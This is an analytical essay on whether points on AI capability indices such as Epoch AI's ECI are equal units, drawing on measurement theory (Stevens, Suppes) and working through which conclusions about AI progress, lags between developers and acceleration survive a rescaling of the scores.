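# Treating AI capability index points as equal units in forecasts and policy

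## What an index point is, and what equal units would mean

A composite capability index is one number per AI model, computed from the model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have almost no tests in common. An index still puts both on one scale. One well-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI publishes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

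People use index scores to rank models ("GPT-5 scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet") and to compare rates of progress ("progress was twice as fast this year as last year"). Only the second use requires equal units. Suppose the best available score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next. The yearly gain doubles, from 10 points to 20. If we relabel the scale so that each point above 140 counts for half as much, the three scores become 130, 140 and 150. Every model keeps its rank, but the two years now show equal progress. Whether progress doubled therefore depends on whether a point above 140 represents as much progress as a point below it.

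### Scales of measurement

Psychologists argued about this long before language models existed. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether people can measure sensations, such as how loud a sound seems. It ended without agreement, mainly because its members disagreed about what "measurement" means. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement. They differ in how much you can change the numbers without losing information.

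Numbers on an ordinal scale show only which of two things is greater. Mineralogists rank hardness this way, from 1 for the softest mineral to 10 for the hardest. The ranking would be the same if they numbered the first four minerals 1, 2, 50 and 51 and gave the rest higher numbers. An ordinal scale permits any monotone rescaling, which is a change to the numbers that keeps their order, even if it stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others.

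Celsius temperatures form an interval scale. The zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary, so we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. This conversion is an affine rescaling, x′ = ax + b with a positive, which moves the zero and changes the unit by the same factor everywhere. Differences therefore keep their proportions. A rise from 20 °C to 30 °C is half as big as a rise from 100 °C to 120 °C, and it is still half as big in Fahrenheit (68 to 86, 212 to 248). Ratios of the temperatures themselves do change. The ratio of 60 °C to 30 °C is 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

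A ratio scale adds a true zero, and the only relabelling it permits is a change of unit, x′ = ax. The Kelvin scale is one. So are minutes: an hour is twice as long as half an hour, whatever unit the clock uses. (Stevens also has a fourth and weaker kind, the nominal scale, for numbers that merely name things, like those on footballers' shirts.)

Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, holds that a statement using numbers is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every relabelling the scale permits. "The sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth" passes this test because it is true whatever the unit, whereas "The mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶" is neither true nor false until somebody names a unit.

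His other example is closer to AI indices. A psychologist has a test that ranks people correctly by intellectual ability but does nothing more, and wants to divide each score by the person's age. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7. Dividing by age gives 0.43 and 0.58, so the twelve-year-old is ahead. But since only the order of the scores is meaningful, the psychologist could equally well change the 3 to a 6 and keep the 7. The seven-year-old would then lead by 0.86 to 0.58, though neither person has changed. "Index points per year" is also a score divided by a time, so it has the same defect on an ordinal scale.

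The two readings of the ECI need different kinds of scale. "Scores higher than" is a claim about order, so it survives any monotone rescaling. "Twice as fast" is a claim about the ratio (z − y)/(y − x), where x, y and z are scores at equally spaced times. An affine rescaling, which multiplies every score by a and adds b, leaves the ratio at two because the b cancels in each subtraction and the a cancels in the division. Other monotone rescalings can change it. The claim therefore needs an interval scale but not a ratio scale, since one can say the pace doubled without knowing what zero capability would be. "GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet", which someone might get by dividing 150 by 130, needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero.

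"Meaningless" is a technical term here, and a weaker criticism than it sounds. Stevens conceded that psychologists average ordinal scores all the time and often learn something from it, though he added that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Whether the type of scale should restrict which statistics people calculate is still in dispute. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts take what *Measured Inference*, a work on scales and statistics, classes as an intermediate position: people may calculate any statistic, but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. That seems about right for reading an AI index. Subtracting two scores does no harm until a conclusion rests on the result.

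Establishing equal units took some work even for temperature. Stevens remarks that people mark off equal degrees by noting equal volumes of expansion, as with mercury in a tube. But in 1896, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach pointed out that different fluids expand at different rates when heated, and that these rates are not in fixed proportion to one another. Mach held that there is no fact of the matter about which fluid expands evenly until scientists agree on a standard fluid. Realists about measurement reply that if temperature had no value apart from the procedure, scientists could hardly make sense of accuracy and error, or of better instruments replacing worse ones. The ECI raises the same issue, because its units depend on the choice of curve as degrees depended on the choice of fluid.

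### From benchmark scores to index points

Epoch AI took its method from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a single formula for every pairing of a model with a benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

The score is an expected value, given as a fraction between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when C equals D. So a model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

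The remaining symbol, α, is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates it with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which sets models unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

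Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the table of known results, looking for values that make the formula's expected scores agree with the observed ones. It uses only the scores, not release dates or computing power. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near 0 or 1 give little information about a model's capability. The estimation is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI reports the mean with a 90% interval around it.

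The benchmark scores don't determine the index's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the differences C − D unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the product α(C − D) unchanged. The expected scores are the same in either case, so benchmark results can't show which version is right. Epoch AI sets both by convention. It first fits the model with the difficulties constrained to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to one, then rescales the results linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. Under an earlier convention, GPT-5 was at 2.7.

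An ECI point is one twentieth of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the index. The scale's two free choices, shift and stretch, are the b and a in the transformation ax + b that an interval scale allows. Anyone who accepts the formula therefore has an interval scale in Stevens's sense, without further assumptions.

The number of index points between two scores on a benchmark depends on the curve the modeller assumes. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 60% takes about 2 points, while going from 80% to 90% takes about 4, because the logistic curve flattens towards the top. With a straight line instead, cut off at 0% and 100%, the two rises would take the same number of points.

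It's tempting to think that enough data would settle the matter, and for some questions data do help: they can show that logistic curves fit badly. They can't rule out a relabelling of the whole scale. Take a new number S that is 1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and doubles with every 10 points of ECI, so that GPT-5 gets 4 and a model at ECI 160 gets 8. Relabel each benchmark's difficulty the same way and call it T. The formula then turns into

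$$\text{score} = \frac{S^{a}}{S^{a} + T^{a}}$$

where a is the benchmark's old slope times about 14.4. This is no uglier than the original, and it predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark. On the ECI, the step from GPT-5 to the model at 160 is half as big as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (10 points against 20). In terms of S it is the bigger of the two, 4 against 3.

Some other indices, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, use a weighted average of benchmark scores instead of a curve. A point is then one percentage point of the average, and a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark always counts as much as a rise from 80% to 90% on it. The average has a natural zero (no task solved) and a ceiling, while the ECI has neither. It supports ratios of tasks solved, but not ratios of ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on reading such scores,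 argues that a model solving half of FrontierMath's 300 hard mathematics problems is probably better at mathematics than one solving a third. This ranks the models but doesn't measure how far apart their abilities are. The size of a gap in an average depends on the weights and on how many easy and hard problems the test-writers happened to include.

### The claim that the scale is linear

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values on its index are "meaningless by themselves", that the scale is arbitrary and has no maximum, and that the two anchor models may change. It also says that the scale is linear, so that "in theory" a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This means that the slope of a trend line has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. The *FAQ* adds that other things people care about need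 not be linear in ECI points. Its example is the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When the index came out, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of that time horizon.

The claim of linearity is true in the sense that, under the formula, 10 more points multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the model starts. The odds are the score divided by what is missing from 100%, so 75% becomes 3 to 1. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. On ARC-AGI, a model at ECI 100 should score about 0.007% and a model at 110 about 0.06%, but Epoch AI clips all observed scores at 0.1% before the fit, so both would be entered as 0.1%. The evidence for progress between 100 and 110 therefore has to come from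 easier benchmarks. We can conclude that this step equals the one between 140 and 150 only if the same logistic shape, shifted and stretched, holds for both easy and hard benchmarks.

This is where the objection comes in. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in August, argues that the assumed curve does for the ECI what the bell curve does for IQ. It dictates the intervals "by fiat". Different benchmarks, he thinks, have no reason to share one shape, and in practice they look S-shaped to varying degrees. Drop the assumption that they do share it, and the scores fix each model's position only up to a monotone rescaling. On that view the ECI is an ordinal scale with finer-looking markings, and "is the jump from 140 to 150 as big as the one from 100 to 110?" has no more of an answer than the same question about IQ. (Lewis considers the choice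 of curve a fairly minor worry in itself. The way benchmarks change along with the models they test bothers him more.)

Both sides accept that the ECI has no true zero and that time horizons and product usefulness need not rise in step with it. Epoch AI supplies a chart that converts any ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. The two sides disagree about whether a point measures the same amount of general capability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test, and Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales". Epoch AI in effect claims that the approximation is good enough for trend lines.

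Equal units can sometimes be derived from order alone, without assuming a curve, by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1964 paper by Luce and Tukey. The method applies when two attributes act together on a third, as the temperature and pressure of a gas act on its volume. If the ordering of the volumes satisfies certain conditions as temperature and pressure vary, that ordering is enough to construct scales with equal units for both. Capability and difficulty act together on a benchmark score in much the same way. However, the simplest version of the test requires that a benchmark that is harder for one model be harder for every model. WeirdML and ARC-AGI already violate this requirement, because ARC-AGI is the harder of the two for a model at 140 and the easier for a model at 150. Such crossings are inevitable when slopes differ between benchmarks, and Epoch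 AI includes the slopes because benchmarks do differ in this way. The ECI's points may still be equal, but the most direct way of showing this isn't available, so the case for equal units has to rest on how well the logistic curve describes the benchmarks.

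## Which conclusions survive a rescaling of the scores

Some conclusions drawn from an index hold whether or not its points are equal units, so we can identify them without deciding whether the logistic curve is right. Let s(t) be the best score any model has reached by date t. A conclusion survives rescaling if, whenever it holds for s(t), it also holds for g(s(t)) for every increasing function g.

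One way to rescale the ECI is 2^(ECI/5), which doubles with every 5 points, as METR's time horizon roughly did when the index came out. Another is ln(ECI − 120), which makes each point count for less than the one below it. There is no particular reason to think this second scale is the right one, but it ranks all models above 120 in the same order as the ECI does.

### What every rescaling leaves alone

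Rescaling the scores preserves the order of the models by definition. A model sets a record if it beats every earlier score, which depends only on that order, so the same models set records on the same dates on every scale.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year from March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, less than a third as long. That ratio compares lengths of time, so it would stay the same if the spacing between index scores changed but their order did not.

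Rescaling also preserves the date on which the best score first reached a given level, because the best score reaches c on the same day that the rescaled best score reaches g(c). A rule that triggers at a threshold therefore triggers on the same day, provided the threshold is converted too. For example, 150 on the ECI becomes 2^30 on the first of the two example scales.

One developer's lag behind another is the time between the dates on which each first reaches a given score. Rescaling the scores without changing their order changes neither date, so the lag stays the same. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI first passed 142.5 with o1 on 17 December 2024, and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, 156 days later. OpenAI first passed 160 with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, 47 days later. On any scale that keeps the order, Anthropic's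 lag at the higher score is less than a third of its lag at the lower one.

The speeds of two developers can be compared as well, provided both cross the same range of scores. If A takes τ_A days to get from score a to score b and B takes τ_B days, then

$$\frac{\text{speed of B}}{\text{speed of A}} = \frac{\big(g(b)-g(a)\big)/\tau_B}{\big(g(b)-g(a)\big)/\tau_A} = \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_B}$$

OpenAI took 492 days to get from 142.5 to 160 and Anthropic took 383, so Anthropic crossed that range about 1.28 times as fast. This ratio stays the same however g stretches the range, because the size of the range cancels.

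A lag estimate can still depend on the units of the index. If an analyst measures the lag at every whole score from 143 to 160 and reports the mean, every index point has the same weight, and rescaling the scores changes the weights. Measuring the lag at each record-setting model and averaging the results avoids this problem. Interpolation also makes the result depend on the units. If someone draws a straight line between two releases to estimate when a developer would have passed 155, the estimated date depends on the scale in which the line is straight.

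### What depends on the spacing

Take three scores x < y < z and ask how the second gap compares with the first. On an ordinal scale the answer can be any positive number r. Set g(x) = 0, g(y) = 1 and g(z) = 1 + r, join these values with straight lines, and continue upwards on both sides. The result is an increasing function, and under it the second gap is exactly r times the first. The order of the scores therefore tells us nothing about the ratio of neighbouring gaps. (It does tell us something when one gap contains the other: the step from x to z is bigger than the step from x to y on every scale.)

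Only an affine rescaling preserves all ratios of score differences. If g preserves the ratio (z − y)/(y − x) for fixed x and y and every z, then g(z) = g(y) + k(z − y), where k = (g(y) − g(x))/(y − x) is a constant, so g is a straight line. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) calls an interval scale that has undergone a non-linear change a "rubber scale".

Whether a lead measured in points is growing or shrinking can depend on the scale. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the model led Anthropic's best by 5.7 ECI points (150.0 against 144.3 for Claude Opus 4.1). When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the lead was slightly smaller, at 5.0 points (161.3 against 156.3 for Claude Opus 4.7). On the scale 2^(ECI/5), the same lead grew more than fourfold. The lag in days doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, which is a good reason to prefer it for judging who is catching up.

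Average slopes have the same problem. The claim that progress was faster in 2025 than in 2023 compares two different stretches of the scale, so the effect of rescaling doesn't cancel out as it did for two developers crossing the same stretch.

Rescaling can also change which group has the higher average score. Suppose one country has models at 130 and 170 and another has two at 148. The first country has the higher mean, 150 to 148. Under ln(ECI − 120), the means are 3.11 and 3.33, so the second country leads. Medians are safer because an order-preserving rescaling keeps the same model in the middle. Rescaling also slightly affects Epoch AI's own estimates, because Epoch publishes the mean of each model's plausible values, and the mean of the rescaled values differs from the rescaled mean. The ends of its intervals are percentiles, so they can be rescaled directly.

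Curvature is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether progress is accelerating. If s and g are smooth, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,g(s(t)) = g'(s)\,s''(t) + g''(s)\,s'(t)^2$$

The first term has the same sign as the original curvature, because g′ is positive. The second can have either sign and any size, depending on how g bends. A trend that accelerates on one scale can therefore decelerate on another. The inflection point, the date when an S-shaped trend stops speeding up and starts slowing down, also depends on the scale. If a benchmark's score follows a logistic curve over time, its odds grow exponentially and the logarithm of its odds grows linearly, with no inflection point.

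Finally, consider a forecaster who draws a line through two scores, s₁ at t₁ and s₂ at t₂, and extends it to a target c. On the relabelled scale the line arrives at

$$t_2 + (t_2 - t_1)\,\frac{g(c)-g(s_2)}{g(s_2)-g(s_1)}$$

The fraction is a ratio of neighbouring gaps, and as shown above, rescaling can give that ratio any value. The date a straight-line extrapolation gives for reaching a score therefore stays the same only under affine rescalings, whereas the date on which a score was actually passed stays the same under every rescaling.

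### Straightening a trend

It is possible to go further and make any smooth rising trend perfectly straight. Suppose s(t) rises throughout, with s′(t) > 0. Then each score occurs on exactly one date, and we can define g(c) as the date on which the trend reaches c. In symbols, g is the inverse function s⁻¹. It is increasing, and

$$g(s(t)) = s^{-1}(s(t)) = t$$

which is a straight line with slope 1. The same trick produces any other shape. For a smooth rising curve f, the relabelling f(s⁻¹(c)) turns the trend into f(t). An exponential, a straight line and a curve that levels off are thus all relabellings of one another, and order alone can't choose between them.

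A rescaling can straighten only one trend at a time. Suppose we replace each score with the date on which OpenAI reached it, which makes OpenAI's trend straight by construction. Anthropic's score at date t then becomes t minus its lag behind OpenAI. Between the original scores of 142.5 and 160, Anthropic gains 492 days of OpenAI's progress in 383 days, so its slope averages 1.28. The rescaling removes any acceleration from OpenAI's trend but doesn't change the comparison between the two companies.

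### The exception: a sharp kink

A trend can change speed gradually, which we may call a bend, or all at once, which is a kink. Kinks are harder to relabel away. Suppose s(t) is continuous at t₀, where its value is c, and that its slope is m₁ just before and m₂ just after, both positive. Suppose also that g is differentiable at c with g′(c) ≠ 0. For a small step h forward in time,

$$\frac{g(s(t_0+h))-g(c)}{h} = \frac{g(s(t_0+h))-g(c)}{s(t_0+h)-c}\cdot\frac{s(t_0+h)-c}{h}$$

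As h shrinks to zero, the first factor on the right tends to g′(c) and the second to m₂, so the new forward slope is g′(c)m₂. A backward step gives g′(c)m₁ in the same way. Both slopes are taken at the same score, so the rescaling multiplies them by the same number and their ratio is still m₂/m₁. If the rate of progress doubled overnight on one scale, it doubled on every scale of this kind.

The inverse-function trick also straightens a kinked trend, but the g it produces has a kink at c, which is why the condition on g matters. Anyone who attributes the trend's kink to the scale must therefore hold that the index's units change size abruptly at the score the best models had reached on the date of the kink. That would be an odd coincidence. It would be less odd if the tests themselves changed at that score, for example because one family of benchmarks measures models below it and another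 measures models above it.

### Why the exception seldom helps

The kink result is about slopes *just* before and *just* after, whereas real data give slopes over months or years. Epoch AI, fitting two connected line segments to the best ECI scores between December 2021 and December 2025, put the join at 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85. Let us take those two lines as exactly true and relabel them with 2^(ECI/5). The ratio we get depends on how long a period we average over on each side of the join:

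| Period on each side of the join | Slope ratio in ECI points | Slope ratio under 2^(ECI/5) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.85 | 11.0 |
| Three months | 1.85 | 2.8 |
| One week | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Limit at the join | 1.85 | 1.85 |

The theorem is right, and with a one-week window it's nearly exact. But record scores are too rare for a window that short, with only 17 in those four years. GPT-4 set one in March 2023, and the next model to beat it in that table, Claude 3 Opus, came out at the end of February 2024. Short windows also magnify errors in the scores. If each of two scores is off by about 2 points (roughly what Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 Turbo in a later table implies) and the errors are independent, the slope between models released three months apart is off by about 11 points a year, which is as large as the slopes being compared. A longer window reduces this error but makes the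 answer depend more on the choice of scale.

The same scarcity makes it hard to tell whether there was a kink at all. Replace the sharp corner with a rounded one,

$$s(t) = s_0 + 11.9\,t + 3.56\sqrt{t^2 + 0.25}$$

with t in years from the join. The slope of this curve is 8.7 points a year one year before the join and 15.1 one year after, so most of the change is spread over two years. Yet the curve is never more than 1.8 points from the two straight lines. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released one day after the fitted join, has a 90% interval in that edition from 116.7 to 129.5. The rounded curve has no kink, so some smooth g straightens it completely.

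Epoch AI's resampling leaves the date and sharpness of the corner uncertain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Epoch AI compared the two segments with a single straight line, which fitted worse, but not with smooth exponential growth. A later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, compares more kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, by how well each predicts held-out data. That is a better way to choose a curve in ECI points. But a hyperbola is smooth, so even if it predicted best, that would be a finding about ECI points and not one that holds on every scale.

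### The break-even stretch

If a change of speed can be relabelled away, the useful thing to know is how much relabelling it takes. Let the index gain m₁ points a year in an earlier period and m₂ in a later one, with slope ratio r = m₂/m₁. Call the average worth of an earlier point 1 and that of a later point v, so that

$$v = \frac{\big(g(z)-g(y)\big)/(z-y)}{\big(g(y)-g(x)\big)/(y-x)}$$

where the index went from x to y in the earlier period and from y to z in the later. Progress in the new units is m₁ a year and then m₂v a year, so the new slope ratio is rv. The speeds are equal when v = 1/r. That is the break-even stretch: a reported doubling vanishes if a later point is worth on average half of an earlier one. If later points are worth less still, the doubling becomes a slowdown. If they are worth more than half, some of the speed-up remains.

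The invented index from the start rose from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next. The two gains are equal if a point in the second year is worth, on average, half as much as a point in the first, and this can happen even if the value of a point falls gradually. If each point is worth a fixed fraction q of the one below it, the gains are equal when q¹⁰(1 + q¹⁰) = 1, which gives q¹⁰ ≈ 0.618 and q ≈ 0.953. Each point is then worth about 5% less than the one before, but the decline compounds, so a point at the top of the range is worth less than a quarter of one at the bottom. The departure from equal units is therefore small between neighbouring models and large between models two years apart.

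Economists face the same problem with surveys that ask people to rate their lives from, say, 0 to 10. Bond and Lang showed in 2019 that some order-preserving relabelling of the answers can reverse virtually any finding from such scales. Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) looks for the smallest departure from equal steps that overturns each published result. It measures the departure by the standard deviation of the step sizes divided by its largest possible value, which gives 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale.

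They applied this to more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers. For about a quarter of the wellbeing results in leading economics journals, some relabelling they consider plausible reverses the sign. If any order-preserving relabelling is allowed, the share rises to about 60%. The signs of the effects of income and unemployment held up fairly well, but their relative size did not, even under mild departures from equal steps. A slope ratio is also a relative size, so this result is a warning for readers of capability indices. It doesn't show how unequal ECI points are, because the evidence about plausible departures comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

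### Three models on three scales

A real example needs scores from a single edition of the index, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score as results come in. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.00 (released 20 June 2024), GPT-5 at 150.00 (7 August 2025) and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29 (23 April 2026). Successive releases are 413 and 259 days apart.

The first stretch covers 20.00 ECI points in 413 days, or 17.7 a year. The second covers 11.29 points in 259 days, or 15.9 a year, which is about 10% slower when measured in ECI points.

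Under 2^(ECI/5) the numbers are huge, so divide them all by 2^26, which changes only the unit. The three models then score 1, 2⁴ = 16 and 2^6.258 = 76.5. The gaps are 15 and 60.5, and

$$\frac{60.5/259}{15/413} = \frac{0.2337}{0.0363} \approx 6.4$$

Under ln(ECI − 120) the scores are ln 10 = 2.303, ln 30 = 3.401 and ln 41.29 = 3.721. The gaps are 1.099 and 0.319, and

$$\frac{0.3194/259}{1.0986/413} = \frac{0.001233}{0.002660} \approx 0.46$$

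| | ECI | 2^(ECI/5) | ln(ECI − 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of second stretch ÷ speed of first | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.46 |
| Average worth of a later point, earlier point = 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.52 |
| Line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro reaches ECI 170 | November 2026 | May 2028 | September 2026 |

The pace fell slightly, rose more than sixfold or halved, depending on the scale, but the ranking and the 413 and 259 days are the same in every column. The slowdown in the first column disappears if a point above 150 is worth 11% more than one below it (a break-even stretch of 1/0.90 = 1.11), so a small change in the scale would overturn a claim that progress slowed over this period.

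Ordinary statistical error could overturn that conclusion too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158.4 to 170.3. With the other two scores held fixed, the second stretch would be a third slower than the first at the bottom of that interval and about 60% faster at the top. A later edition puts the model at 161.71, which makes the second stretch 7% slower instead of 10%. More benchmark results could narrow this uncertainty, but they wouldn't help us choose between the columns of the table, because the same results fit all three scales equally well.

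The dates in the last row come from the extrapolation formula, with 170 converted to each scale along with the models' scores. In ECI points, the line rises 11.29 points in 259 days, so the remaining 8.71 points take another 200 days. The exponential scale gives a later date because 170 is much further away on it, and the logarithmic scale gives an earlier one. Epoch AI fits a line to the record-setting reasoning models (the type introduced by OpenAI's o1 series) and extends it to 1 January 2027, when it reaches about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The interval allows for error in the scores and the scatter of models around the line, but not for the trend being straight on some other scale. In the three-model example, the choice of scale alone moves the date by 20 months.

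## Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI concluded from the spacing of its index scores that AI progress nearly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024. The last section used the two fitted lines behind this claim to show the effect of rescaling. The claim depends on how Epoch AI chose the models, the shape of the curve it fitted, and whether the tests changed at the same time as the models.

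### From 8 points a year to 15

The ECI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because few benchmark results exist for them. For this analysis, Epoch AI included older models with as few as three results and re-estimated the index on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The ranking hardly changed (the largest shift was from 97th place to 102nd). Epoch AI then kept only the 17 models that beat every earlier score, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0.

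It fitted the two connected lines to these 17 data points, trying 5,000 possible dates for the join and keeping the one with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, and the slopes were about 8 index points a year before it and 15 after.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, where lower scores are better. The Akaike criterion was 43.6 for two lines and 48.8 for one, or odds of 13.5 to 1 in favour of the speed-up. The Bayesian criterion, which penalizes each parameter more heavily, was 47.0 for two lines and 50.4 for one, or odds of 5.7 to 1. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines scored better 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% of the time on the Bayesian. This is decent evidence that a single straight line in ECI points is wrong.

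In a shorter account for its newsletter, Epoch AI wrote that improvement had "nearly doubled in pace". It kept the warning that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain but left out the 90% interval for the speed-up. It also cited a similar pattern in METR's time horizon, whose growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Progress sped up on both measures, by a factor of 1.85 on the ECI and 1.4 on time horizon. If an ECI point always corresponded to the same fraction of a doubling in time horizon, the two factors would be equal. Taken at face value, they imply that a later ECI point brought only about three quarters as many doublings as an earlier one (1.4 / 1.85 = 0.76). This is weak evidence of unequal units, because the intervals are wide and the two breaks fall six months apart. The time-horizon result also doesn't clearly corroborate a near-doubling in the pace of progress.

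### The slow year after GPT-4

Only six of the 17 records come before the break. Four of them fall within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. The other two are GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, at the end of February 2024. So it's worth looking at what the early slope of 8 points a year is made of. These are the gains between records in Epoch AI's own table:

| Stretch | ECI points gained | Days | Points a year |
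|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher to GPT-4 | 21.8 | 461 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 1.5 | 392 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 588 | 16.6 |

The early slope averages a period of fast progress and a period of almost none. After the spring of 2024, progress was about as fast as it had been in the lead-up to GPT-4, so in these data the change looks as much like the end of a pause as the start of a new pace.

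We can't rely much on the first row. The 90% interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110, so progress in the first period could have been anywhere from 13 to 34 points a year even if GPT-4's score were exact. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially when it drops the models from before 2023. That is reassuring about the sign of the change, but it doesn't help with the pause, because the record series then starts at GPT-4 and the pause makes up nearly all of the period before the speedup. The length of the pause, unlike the slopes, is the same on any scale.

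The table behind the 2024 claim gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a release date of 24 May 2024. A later edition by Epoch AI lists two versions of that model, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. The first analysis therefore seems to have dated to May a score that Google reached in September. This apparent error has little effect on the result. If we replace that record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June and refit the two lines, the best-fitting breakpoint moves to early May 2024 and the later slope is about twice the earlier one.

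### A corner or a curve

Epoch AI's trend line is about 1.85 times as steep after April 2024 as before it, so progress didn't speed up if a point gained after that date is worth on average about 54% of a point gained before it (53% using the rounded 90% speed-up). The interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio gives break-even values from 77% down to 32%. If the worth of a point falls steadily along Epoch AI's two lines, the average speeds are equal when each point is worth a little under 3% less than the point below it. A point at 154 is then worth somewhat less than 30% of a point at 110. If later points are instead worth more, as they are if the real unit of progress is a minute of task length, the speed-up was even larger than reported.

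A smooth relabelling can remove a bend completely but not a sharp corner, and Epoch AI's first analysis tested its corner only against a straight line. The same two criteria can be worked out for a quadratic, which is a smooth curve with no corner, on the same 17 records:

| Shape | Parameters | Akaike criterion | Bayesian criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
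| Two lines with a corner | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The trend with a corner still scores better than the quadratic, but the odds in its favor are only about 3.5 to 1 on the Akaike criterion and 2.3 to 1 on the Bayesian one. A reader who began with a mild preference for smooth change could keep that preference.

The date doesn't quite fit the suggested cause either. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the date when the fitted trend speeds up and more than three weeks after the end of that date's 90% interval.

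The April date may result partly from fitting two lines that have to meet, which can't represent a jump. If the best score jumped by several points in September 2024 and then kept rising faster than before, the best-fitting connected lines would start the steeper part before September. A fair test of the reasoning-model explanation therefore has to allow for a jump.

### Four measures and eight curves

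Epoch AI ran that test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published on 16 April 2026, using four measures of capability. The first was the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the second was METR's time horizon at 50% success. Epoch AI built the other two by fitting logistic curves to results on individual questions. One was a mathematics index based on several sets of competition and research-level problems, and the other was an index based on WeirdML V2, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

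For each measure it fitted eight curves, ordered by how fast they grow:

- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, free to differ in height as well as slope
- a line with at most one corner
- a line whose slope grows with the logarithm of time
- a quadratic
- a power law
- an exponential
- a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date

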